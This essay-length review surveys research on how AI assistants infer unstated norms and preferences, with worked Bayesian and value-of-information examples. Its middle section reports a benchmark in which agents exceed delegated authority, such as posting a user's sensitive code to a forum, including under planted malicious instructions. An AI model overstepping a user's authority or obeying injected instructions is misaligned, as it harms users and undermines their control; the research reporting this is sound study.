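In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account, the mover walks around the vase because she would face consequences for breaking it. Leibo and colleagues would say she does it because that is what movers do. These explanations usually predict the same behaviour, but the first suggests adding a penalty for predicted disapproval to a system that maximises reward. If the second is right, training a model on enough human writing already gives it much of what it needs.

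In the theory, explicit and implicit norms work through different mechanisms. A new explicit norm is a memory that affects what a person does only when she recalls it. An implicit norm is part of the pattern-completing network itself and works without recall. Leibo and colleagues associate explicit norms with the hippocampus, which handles new memories, and implicit norms with the neocortex, which learns slowly. In a language model, explicit norms correspond to text in the prompt, and implicit norms to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. "Copy the account lead" is a line in the assistant's prompt, while what it has learned about how warmly to address a superior is in its weights. Repetition can turn an explicit norm into an implicit one, as when an employee looks up the rule about account leads in her first week and follows it without thinking by her third month.

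According to Leibo and colleagues, "Repetition changes implicit norms, not reflection." A person who feels she ought to give money to people in a distant country can argue herself out of it by noting that richer people don't give. Arguments are unlikely to make her comfortable standing very close to strangers, but after a year in a city where everyone does so, she may stop noticing. Leibo and colleagues also hold that implicit norms tend to win when they conflict with explicit ones. They compare this to language models, where changing the weights produces a desired behaviour much more robustly than asking for it in the prompt.

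Most of this is theory. The 2026 paper has no experiment of its own, and it presents its predictions, that populations tend to keep their norms and that newcomers adopt them, as conjectures. It relies on other researchers' studies for support. In one, participants distracted by a second task made the same moral judgements as before but stopped rationalising them, which fits the idea that judgements come from implicit norms and justifications from recalled ones. In another, by Damon Centola and colleagues, a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority exceeded about 25 percent of the group.

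Neither study compares repetition with reflection as a way of changing an implicit norm, and everyday experience seems to offer counterexamples. A man who learns that his usual joke hurts a colleague may never tell it again. Leibo and colleagues could reply that he is now following an explicit rule and will slip when he is tired or distracted, which an experiment could check. They argue more broadly that pattern completion explains everything that theories of reward and preference explain, with fewer assumptions. This supports their theory less than it seems to, because almost any behaviour completes some pattern, so the theory predicts little.

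### The sweet wrapper and the lost phone

Amodei and colleagues also described a cleaning robot that should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but set aside a lost phone for its owner. It is easy to write a reward function for a clean floor, but much harder to include an exception for anything somebody might come back for. A large literature assumed that designers would have to specify such common-sense constraints somehow.

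Leibo and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models have changed this. A model has already learned that a phone is more likely than a wrapper to belong to someone, so a user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. The researchers expect the remaining failures to resemble an actor forgetting his part, as when someone tricks a chatbot into breaking its rules, rather than the indifference to side effects that made the robot with the boxes worrying.

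They are probably right about what models know, at least in clear cases. But the wrapper and the phone only illustrate the claim without testing it, and they are an easy example because people often write about lost phones. A paper napkin with a sketch on it would be harder, because it could be rubbish or the only copy of somebody's design, and a human janitor might get it wrong too.

A model can know a norm and still fail to apply it in the middle of a job. Asking a model whether a cleaner should throw away a phone alerts it to the problem. A robot clearing its fortieth desk under an instruction to leave every surface empty gets no such prompt, and has to notice for itself that the object in its gripper is an exception. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found failures of this kind on their simulated phone, where models often did not look for an unstated requirement that they could have found.

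A direct test would be to ask a model whether an action is acceptable and then see whether it takes that action during a task. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of authority includes only the second step. But it puts the same models under different kinds of pressure, so it gives some idea of how much their behavior depends on things other than what they know.

### Limits on authority that nobody stated

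Agency law distinguishes express authority, which the principal states, from implied authority, which covers whatever is necessary or incidental to the job. If a manager asks her AI assistant to book a dinner with a client, she has implied that it may contact the restaurant, but not that it may invite the client's boss. The assistant has to remember what she said to know its express authority, but to know its implied authority, it has to judge what the job includes, which depends on norms about how people delegate.

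Zhang and colleagues collected their 44 real cases from online forums, news reports, legal and policy documents and research papers. In a task based on one of them, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a compilation error and allows it to consult a forum. The agent exceeds its authority by using the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then completes the task by reporting the correct fix. The team derived 242 further tasks from such cases by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure while preserving the structure of the boundary on the agent's authority. Throughout each task, the agent could consult a simulated user, who answered its questions and refused anything outside the assignment.

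The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Each ran at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. The overall rate of overstepping was 19.2 percent, ranging from 10.5 percent for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for one of GLM 5.3. The rate was nearly the same in completed runs, at 19.1 percent, so completing a task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within bounds. GLM 5.3, which completed about 95 percent of its tasks, had the highest rates of completing a task and overstepping in the same run.

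One comparison uses 87 pairs of tasks that differ in the source of the pressure to overstep. In one version, somebody has planted a malicious instruction in the material the agent reads. In the other, the pressure comes from ordinary circumstances, such as an urgent item next to the assigned ones, a permitted procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut, or a person without authority who makes an extra step sound reasonable. Agents overstepped in 17.6 percent of runs with malicious instructions and 23.5 percent of runs with ordinary pressure.

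The model presumably has the same knowledge of delegation in both versions, so the difference must come from how it uses that knowledge or how clear the boundary is to it. The harness also mattered, since with the same weights and tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5 percent of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9 percent in Anthropic's. These results are consistent with Leibo and colleagues' claim that models have extensive knowledge of common-sense constraints, but they count against the idea that such knowledge is enough. Many of the failures look more like carelessness about side effects than like losing track of a role.

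Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The association remained after the team adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and domain. The share of runs in which models asked ranged from 8.3 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Asking may well help, but the study can't establish that it does, because agents may have asked more often when the boundary was easy to notice. The simulated user also had a fixed intention and always replied, whereas a real manager may be unavailable or, after several requests, may approve one without reading it.

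Zhang and colleagues counted only the oversteps they had listed in advance, so their figures may leave out others. Each run had a five-minute deadline, so the results provide little evidence about longer assignments. The study also did not compare the agents with human assistants, who exceed their instructions too. None of the six main findings compares tasks where the user states a limit with tasks where she leaves it implied, so the findings don't show how much a plain "don't post anything" would have helped.

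Chen and colleagues come closer to that contrast with pairs of conversations in which the user either accepted a standing arrangement or said nothing about it. An assistant fails their test if it mistakes silence for permission or ignores permission it was given.

Implied limits are also hard to score. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the user asks an AI agent to send her performance dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also includes the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer judged that this went beyond the request, while the judge model treated the additions as context. Many users would welcome the venue, and some would object to the memo.

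Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, use an idea from organisation theory to explain why AI agents may follow instructions too readily. A subordinate who accepts someone's authority has a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions she carries out without much thought. They argue that safety training and system instructions determine this zone for current AI systems, which comply with anything that doesn't clearly violate them. An instruction to delete the drafts in a shared folder violates neither, so a model may carry it out even if half the drafts belong to a colleague. When agents pass work along a chain, a small misreading by one can carry through to the rest.

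They propose that agents stop and question requests that are safe but ambiguous, and they want tighter control over actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email rather than drafting one. They have not tested this. Pochampally and colleagues' students wanted to approve an email before it went out, which fits the proposal. But an agent that questions too much will annoy people, as Garfinkel's students did.

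*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends relying less on the agent's judgement. Whenever the agent tries to act, software outside the model would check the action against what the user delegated. This can stop a forum post that the user plainly ruled out. But the software needs a description of what she delegated, and if she left part of it implicit, someone has to fill that gap before the software can check actions against that part.

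### Terms that developers supply

Developers have begun to write down some of the norms that instructions leave unstated. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and to attend to unstated goals and standards. It suggests that Claude consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. Anthropic lists staying within the scope of what others have asked and authorised as one of that professional's standards.

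In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to follow the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. The September 2025 version adds rules for agents. An agent should work within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects the user accepts, and when it must stop and ask.

Anthropic's comparison with a professional works like Leibo and colleagues' janitor example. It lets the model apply norms it already knows to cases that nobody listed. But professional norms don't settle every case. Some executive assistants answer clients in their employer's name and others never would, and no custom yet exists for software that does an assistant's job. An agreed scope is easier to check, but the manager has to do some of the specifying she hoped to avoid when she wrote "handle my scheduling and routine mail".

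Both companies say they use these texts in training, so the models don't learn the rules only from a prompt. If Leibo and colleagues are right, this should make the rules more robust, but the models do not yet follow them reliably. Zhang and colleagues ran their tests months after both texts appeared. In the matched tasks where overstepping caused direct harm, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 16.1 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 16.3 percent.

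## Inferring expectations from what people do

Office norms can guide the manager's assistant in its first week, but they are much the same for everyone in the firm. To learn what she herself expects, the assistant can watch what she does with its work, such as shortening a draft, declining an invitation, or taking back a thread she had handed over. Each act has several possible explanations, so the assistant needs a way to judge which is more likely.

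### From an edit to a belief

The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem in 2000, assuming that the person acts optimally. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that many reward functions will generally fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that values every act equally fits anything a person could do.

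The Bayesian version keeps all the candidates and gives each a probability. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits the earliest formulation to Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir in 2007. It needs a list of hypotheses about what the person wants, a prior probability for each, and a model of how she would act if a given hypothesis were true. The usual model, in which better acts are likelier but never certain, is:

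P(act | hypothesis) = exp(β × value of the act) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all the acts open to her

The value of an act includes its later consequences. To update its beliefs, the system multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that the person would act as they did if that hypothesis were true. It then divides the products by their sum so that the results add up to 1.

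Suppose the assistant considers two hypotheses about the manager. Under A, she likes short mail, and shortening a draft is worth 2 more to her than leaving it as it is. Under B, she doesn't care about length, so the difference is 0. The prior for A is 0.3, and β is 1. Under A, she shortens a draft with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 0.88. Under B, the probability is 0.5, because the two acts have equal value.

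She shortens a draft. Multiplying the prior probabilities of A and B by the probability of that edit under each gives 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.264 for A and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for B. A's new probability is 0.264 divided by the sum of the two, or about 0.43. It rises to about 0.57 after she shortens a second draft and to 0.70 after a third.

An untouched draft would be stronger evidence than a shortened one. Under A, she leaves a draft alone only 12 percent of the time, so if she left one alone after two edits, the probability of A would fall from 0.57 to 0.24.

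β measures how reliably she picks the better act. If it is 0, she acts at random, and her edits reveal nothing. If it is very high, she almost never makes a mistake. One shortened draft still can't raise A above 0.46, since under B she would shorten half of all drafts anyway. But exceptions become devastating. With β at 5, a single untouched draft would cut A from 0.3 to about 0.00004, even if she had only been running for a train.

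*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula for a person who settles for choices that are, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a lower β. The formula is still used, for example in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which calls β a rationality coefficient.

β and value appear in the formula only as a product. A manager who strongly dislikes long mail but edits carelessly therefore looks the same as one who mildly dislikes it and edits with care. Her edits alone cannot separate the two, so the designer has to assume a β or estimate it from choices where her wishes are already clear. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that learned from demonstrations did best with an intermediate setting. When it expected nearly random behaviour, it learned nothing, and when it expected perfection,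 too many reward functions led to the same demonstration.

So far the assistant has considered only her tastes. Hypothesis C is that people in her office keep messages to superiors short, so shortening is worth 2 when a draft goes to her boss and 0 otherwise. Suppose the assistant starts again with priors of 0.3 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C, and both of the drafts she shortened were to her boss. The probabilities are now 0.45 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.30 for C. A and C have both risen, but their ratio is still three to two, because she would be equally likely to shorten a message to her boss under either hypothesis. After a hundred such edits, the probability of B would be almost zero, and those of A and C would be 0.60 and 0.40.

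Then the assistant drafts a message to someone on her team. If she leaves it alone, the probability of A drops to 0.17 and that of C rises to 0.46. If she shortens it, A rises to 0.59 and C falls to 0.22. Unless the assistant asks her, it needs to see how she handles messages to a different kind of recipient, because more messages to her boss won't help it tell A from C.

### What counts as evidence

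Edits are only one source of evidence. Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of behaviour as choices, often from options that nobody listed. To interpret a choice, a system needs to know what else the person could have done and what each option would mean for the system's own behaviour. They call the second of these a grounding. The following example applies their scheme to the manager.

| What she does | What she could have done | What the assistant may infer |
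|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two drafts | Picked the other | The chosen draft is better. |
| Edits a draft | Made any other edit | Her version is better than the other edits would have produced. |
| Stops the assistant halfway through a task | Let it carry on | Stopping there is better than what was about to happen. |
| Says "don't email suppliers today" | Given another instruction, such as "do nothing" | Other work should continue. |
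| Marks a reply as bad | Marked it as good | The reply was worse than she expected. |

The kind of feedback a user chooses is also evidence. If she takes over a thread when she could have edited the assistant's draft, the draft was probably too flawed to fix.

The system has to guess the middle column, which makes it the weak point. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) observes that a robot using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning typically assumes the person could have given any demonstration, when people's real options are narrower. A manager who reads her email on a phone in a taxi can easily delete a paragraph but is unlikely to write a new one. If the assistant assumes she could have made any edit, after a week of her travel it will infer that she likes short emails. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model of the person, a system can infer a worse reward function than a designer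 would have written by hand.

A robot can infer people's preferences even when they are absent. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In their example, a robot must cross a room containing a vase that its instructions don't mention, like the box-carrying robot that Amodei and colleagues imagined. A person named Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is intact. That would be unlikely if she didn't care about it, so the robot infers that she does.

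The method considers the paths Alice could have taken to leave the room as it is, and looks for the reward function that makes this result most probable. In tests in small simulated worlds, the robot avoided the vase, and when it found apples in a basket, it worked out without instructions that it should pick more. Robots using two other methods, which only penalised changes to the world, never picked any apples.

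The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preference and broke it. In another test, Alice had a toy train that ran on batteries and had used up one of them. The robot correctly inferred that she wanted the train to run, but it also inferred that she didn't want batteries, because either preference would explain why one was gone. This did no harm in the test, but a robot with the same belief might throw out her spares.

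Shah and colleagues gave the robot full knowledge of how its world works and a hand-written list of features that might matter, assumptions they call unrealistic. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), relaxed them by training a model to work backwards from the observed state. One remaining limit it notes is that Bob's room may be messy only because he is too busy to clean it. The original method also assumes a single Alice, but the folders on the manager's shared drive are the work of a dozen colleagues and her predecessor, so it is unclear whose preferences they reflect.

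### People who know they are teaching

Unlike Alice, who did not arrange her room to instruct a robot, the manager knows that her assistant learns from her edits, and this may change how she edits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model such cases as an assistance game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. Only the human knows what she wants, and the robot starts with a probability for each possibility. The robot aims to serve her preferences, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it makes coffee for her rather than trying to get coffee for itself.

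In the main example, a woman makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and each staple 0.51. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she clearly prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1.00, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

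A good teacher therefore acts differently when someone is learning from her. In simulations with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach did better on all three measures than demonstrations by an expert acting for herself. The manager may likewise rewrite a routine note more carefully than it deserves so that the assistant gets later ones right. If the assistant assumes she is only fixing that note, it will conclude that routine notes matter a great deal to her.

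Good strategies for these games are hard to compute. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that the few earlier studies used about ten possible goals or fewer, while its own setting has around 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version in which both sides learn over repeated rounds. The algorithms are guaranteed to approach about 63 percent of the reward of the best joint strategy. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a conjecture that most computer scientists accept is false.

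A more basic limitation is that the human in an assistance game knows what she wants from the start and never changes her mind. This fits the manager's dislike of early meetings, but not lunch invitations, which she has no opinion about yet. Preferences that change over time are also a problem, because old evidence about them becomes misleading.

### Edits and silence

Edits to language models' drafts are a plentiful source of evidence, because people make them for their own purposes and don't need to be paid. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to learn from them. A developer can train the system to imitate the edited text. The developer can also treat the edit as a preference, which implies only that the new text is better than the old, or train the system to reduce how much people edit.

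These readings differ most when the user changes nothing. If edited texts are treated as examples to imitate, an untouched draft becomes an example too. If edits are treated as preferences between two versions, an untouched draft provides no information, because there is only one version. If the amount of editing is treated as a penalty to minimize, an untouched draft gets the best possible score, zero.

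The researchers tested the first two readings on emails and summaries, and left out the third because it was hard to implement. Another language model played the user. This simulated user had hidden preferences, such as a professional greeting and closing, which varied with the kind of source text. A thorough user edited each draft to meet all of these preferences, while a partial user edited it to meet only some. After training, the researchers measured how many words a thorough user had to insert, delete or replace, relative to the length of the draft.

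For summaries, the untrained model scored about 0.95, where lower is better. Imitating the thorough user's edits lowered this to 0.54, but imitating the partial user's edits lowered it only to 0.93, because the system also learned to reproduce what the partial user left unedited, much of which did not match that user's preferences. Treating the same partial edits as preferences worked somewhat better, at 0.83, but with thorough edits this approach scored 1.08, worse than no training. For emails, treating edits as preferences scored 0.34 with either kind of user, compared with about 0.5 for the untrained model. Two methods that combined both ways of using the edits stayed within about 0.16 of the best score in every setting.

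Each figure averages only three runs, and Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users for future work. Their partial user also skips corrections at random, whereas the manager skips them when she is busy. She is busiest when several clients are waiting for replies, so the assistant would get the fewest corrections on the most important mail.

Evidence from outside language models suggests that not objecting is weak evidence of approval. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, cite a finding that people ignore cookie banners 70 percent of the time and click on them for privacy reasons only 10 percent of the time. Many users also keep default settings they don't want because changing them is a nuisance. Serramia and colleagues propose predicting a user's missing preferences from those of similar users and turning high-confidence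 predictions into rules for the assistant. If people who otherwise share the manager's privacy settings refuse to let an app read their contacts, her assistant would refuse too.

They haven't tested the proposal, and it is safer for predicting refusals than permissions. A wrongly predicted refusal slightly inconveniences the manager, whereas a wrongly predicted permission lets the assistant do something she never allowed. Her silence isn't permission either. Even if she has sent fifty client drafts unchanged, the assistant still needs her permission to send the next one.

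The Bayesian model can account for this by including the possibility that the manager left a draft alone because she never read it. If she reads only half of the drafts before they go out, she will leave many alone even if she dislikes long mail. Under A, the probability of an untouched draft becomes 0.56, because she doesn't look at half of them and leaves 12 percent of the rest. Under B it is 0.75. An untouched draft after the first two edits would now lower the probability of A from 0.57 to about 0.50, compared with 0.24 in the simpler model. The assistant could make a better estimate if it knew which drafts she had opened.

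### Norms that look like tastes

Some researchers have tried to infer a group's norms directly from its behaviour. An early experiment, *Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023), used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Copies of GPT-4 played the users and followed a hidden policy, such as "be selfish when making offers", while another copy played the assistant. After each of five rounds of training, a language model reviewed the games and rewrote the assistant's policy to match the users' behaviour.

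When all the users shared one policy, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after one revision. When 80 percent of the users were selfish and 20 percent altruistic, about 80 percent of the 20 runs produced a selfish assistant and the rest an altruistic one. Each assistant had therefore adopted one subgroup's policy as if it were the whole group's. The assistant also learned more slowly when altruistic users were rude or selfish users were fawning.

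The policies did not carry over to an unfamiliar currency. An assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars made offers closer to its initial altruistic policy when dividing grams of medicine. Fränken and colleagues count this as a failure to generalise, which is correct for their design because the users' policy covered all offers. But an assistant cannot tell from offers in dollars whether a group would also be selfish with medicine, and many people who bargain hard over money would not be. This is the same problem as with hypotheses A and C, where only a new kind of case could distinguish the candidates.

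*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied people instead of simulated users. In the study, 96 participants played a game in pairs, one controlling a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, with both approaching the same crossing. Players could only change their speed, and they lost points for doing so. The first to cross earned 50 points, while in a collision the pedestrian lost 150 and the vehicle lost 100. The team compared good and bad outcomes in 3,456 encounters and derived three principles.

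- It should become clear early who will go first. The team measured this by the entropy of the predicted outcome, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each of three results: pedestrian first, vehicle first, or collision. Entropy is near 0 when one result is almost certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely.
- One player should claim priority while the other yields. An angle for each player runs from 0 degrees for pure self-interest to 90 for pure altruism, and in good encounters the two angles add up to about 90.
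- The player with the advantage, such as a shorter distance or higher speed, should usually go first.

Five language models did poorly when given only a neutral description of the game. Three of them ran a higher estimated risk of collision than humans did without getting across first any more often. Adding the three principles to the prompt improved all five. Language models respond too slowly to play in real time, so the researchers trained small networks to copy one model's decisions under different prompts and had 24 new participants play against them. The network that copied the model with the principles and its human partner together earned almost four times as many points as a pair whose network copied the model without them, and 43 percent more than pairs of humans had. They earned only 12 percent more than a pair whose network copied the model when its prompt simply put avoiding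 collisions first.

Other networks learned by imitating the human players. None did as well in games between networks, and the one trained only on the best encounters did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because the best encounters didn't show how people recover from a bad start. Yang and colleagues conclude that a system can't learn norms by imitating behaviour and needs them stated explicitly. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from a few small networks and one game. The researchers had also turned the principles into advice for that game before giving them to the model.

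It is also unclear whether the three principles are norms or just descriptions of how to play the game well. The team ranked encounters by points under its own scoring rule and did not measure whether players approved of each other's conduct. Fränken and colleagues go further and treat their users' preferences and the group's norms as the same shared policy.

The difference matters for the manager's assistant. Suppose it has established that she writes briefly to her boss and at length to everyone else. This could be an office norm or her own habit. Both explanations predict her messages in this job equally well, so the assistant can't tell them apart from her edits, however many it sees and whoever the recipients are. It can learn more from her colleagues' messages. A norm becomes more likely if they also write briefly to the boss, and more likely still if the boss complains about the one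 person who doesn't.

If a user's brevity is her own habit, she can drop it whenever she likes, and the assistant only needs to follow her instruction. If it is a norm at her firm, the assistant should still follow her instruction, but it could first mention that her boss may mind. When she moves to another firm, the assistant should keep what it has learned about her habits but learn the new firm's norms.

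An assistant can make a worse mistake when she follows a norm she dislikes. Suppose she answers client calls on Sunday evenings because everyone in her department does and it would look bad not to. An assistant that considers only her tastes can only conclude from fifty Sundays of answered calls that she likes taking them, and it may start offering clients that slot.

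## Choosing which questions to ask

A supplier asks the manager whether Thursday's delivery can move to Friday, and her AI assistant drafts a reply. It has never seen her deal with this supplier, so it can't tell from her past edits whether she would mind software answering him in her name. The assistant could send the reply, leave it in her drafts for her to approve later, or interrupt her to ask.

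### What an answer is worth

Whether to interrupt her depends on the value of information, which is how much better the assistant's decision is expected to be if it learns the answer to a question first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for agents built on language models:

Value of a question = sum over all answers of [P(answer) × V(beliefs after that answer)] − V(beliefs now)

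V is the expected utility of the best action under a given set of beliefs. For each question it could ask, the agent calculates how much the answer is expected to increase V, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts on its current beliefs if no result is above zero.

Suppose sending the reply is worth 10 if the manager doesn't mind and −40 if she does. Holding it for approval is worth 6 either way, because the supplier gets the reply late. If there is a 30 percent chance that she minds, sending is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5 on average, so without asking, the assistant should hold the reply. If it asked first and she answered truthfully, it would send the reply in 70 percent of cases and hold it in the rest, for an expected 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. Her answer is therefore worth 8.8 − 6 = 2.8, and the assistant should ask only if the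 harm from interrupting her is less than 2.8 on the same scale.

If the assistant is 95 percent sure that she doesn't mind, sending has an expected value of 7.5, which is better than holding. A truthful answer would raise the expected value to 9.8, so the answer is worth 2.3. Asking is still worth almost as much as before because a mistake, though rare, would be so harmful.

| Chance that she minds | Sending now | Holding | With a truthful answer first | Value of asking |
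|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 6 | 9.96 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 6 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| 8% | 6 | 6 | 9.68 | 3.68 |
| 30% | −5 | 6 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| 50% | −15 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 90% | −35 | 6 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

The value peaks at 8 percent, where sending and holding are equally good. At 50 percent the assistant is least sure what she thinks, but the answer matters less because holding is clearly the better choice. A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90 percent sure" would make the assistant ask at 50 percent but not at 5 percent, although the answer is worth more at 5 percent.

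These figures assume that she answers truthfully and with some thought. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that she minds, and she answers from her phone between meetings and is right only nine times in ten. The value of asking falls from 2.8 to about 1.1. If she is right only eight times in ten, it falls to zero, because even after she said she didn't mind, there would be a nearly 10 percent chance that she did, and the assistant should still hold the reply.

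An answer can also change what the assistant is allowed to do. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lists authorisation, along with beliefs and the value of later actions, among the things an answer must change for its information to have value. If the email came from a client, the assistant could only hold until the manager allowed it to send a reply, even with a 5 percent chance that she minds. Asking would then be worth 9.8 − 6 = 3.8 instead of 2.3.

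The burden of interrupting someone is harder to quantify. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty per question and describe this as a simplification, because measuring how much effort a question demands of someone is an open research problem. A fixed penalty is plainly wrong for the manager, because a question disrupts her more during a client call than at the end of the day, and the tenth question of an afternoon probably annoys her more than the first. The assistant could save its questions until she is free, but then the supplier has to wait.

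### From interviews to generated questions

Dong and colleagues trace the value of information to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1966 article by Ronald Howard. In 1976, Raiffa and Ralph Keeney published a standard account of how to question someone whose options differ in several respects. For example, an analyst might ask how much more the person would pay for faster delivery.

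Full interviews of this kind collect far more information than most decisions need. In 2000, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed starting from a probability distribution over what people tend to want, asking whichever question had the highest value of information, and stopping once further answers could improve the decision only slightly. In 2002, Craig Boutilier treated the whole interview as one planning problem. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that this approach accounts for questions that are useful only because they help the system choose what to ask next. Learning which project a supplier works on may not settle whether the assistant should reply, but it could help the assistant choose which arrangement to ask about. Dong and colleagues' formula looks only one question ahead,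 so it would miss this benefit.

Designers of these earlier systems typically had to list the possible outcomes and questions beforehand. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that a language model could write the questions itself, an approach they called generative active task elicitation (GATE).

GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some participants got yes-or-no questions and some got open-ended ones. For others, the model invented cases for them to judge, such as a particular article or address. All of them then judged new examples, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgements from the transcript. A comparison group had up to five minutes to write a description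 of their preferences, which GPT-4 used to make its predictions.

Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written descriptions in all three subject areas, although the study was too small to establish the difference for moral judgements. The other two kinds of question had more mixed results. Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and generally less demanding when they only had to answer yes or no, or judge a case.

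Questions helped partly because people overestimated how much their descriptions covered. People who described their taste in articles rated the coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test examples and at 3.9 afterwards. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". GPT-4 predicted people's judgments of email addresses slightly worse with their descriptions than with no information, though the difference may have been due to chance.

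Li and colleagues had 388 participants, but only 19 to 31 for each method in each subject area. They told GPT-4 to ask the most informative question it could, and it kept asking until time ran out. Their results show that a model can write useful questions, but not that it can tell when a question is worth interrupting someone for.

### Calculating when to stop

Dong and colleagues had the model make that calculation. It assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and considers a few questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers. For each answer, it estimates how likely the user is to give it and how it would change those probabilities. They tested this on four kinds of task: guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient from a medical chat, choosing a flight, and shopping from a vague instruction. They compared it with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions,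 asked when unsure, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold.

The calculation needed no tuning, yet it matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the competing methods to each task. In one set of tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash played a game in which correctly identifying an animal was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. When each question reduced the score by 0.05, the calculation scored 5.01 and the best competing method scored 3.65.

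It lost at higher costs, scoring 1.38 against 2.28 when a question cost 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. An agent that estimated the value of its questions correctly should do no worse on average than one that never asks, so the model probably overestimated what it would gain from the answers. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals, and diagnoses accounted for most of the reward. An assistant that relies on such estimates should therefore ask only if the calculated value is well above the cost when an interruption has a high cost.

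### Questions for a new user

One answer can reveal several preferences if they tend to go together. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system that learns these correlations from other users' complete profiles. After each answer from a new user, the system updates its estimates of all their preferences, including those it hasn't asked about. If the user rejects a conversational tone, it might ask next about formal definitions, but if they like that tone, it might ask about humour.

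The team tested it only with simulated users, on questions in medicine, mathematics, common sense and social reasoning. Each user cared about two to four, on average, of 15 possible preferences about how the system should answer, such as the level of detail. On the team's scale, a response written with no knowledge of the user's preferences scores 0 and one written with full knowledge scores 100. After five questions, the system averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for a language model that had learned to ask through reinforcement learning.

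A third system asked nothing and assumed that every user had average preferences. It scored between 72 and 82 depending on the subject, or about 75.5 overall. Asking five well-chosen questions therefore gained only about five points, and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored lower than the system that asked nothing. Most of the benefit came from knowing which preferences tend to occur together. Choosing each question in light of earlier answers helped a little, since random questions needed six turns to match five turns of adaptive ones.

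This suggests that the manager's assistant can rely largely on sensible defaults and should ask mainly about points where she may differ from other people. Bose and colleagues' system doesn't quite do this, because it chooses questions by how much they reduce its uncertainty about the user. It could ask about her taste in greetings even when a wrong greeting would do no harm.

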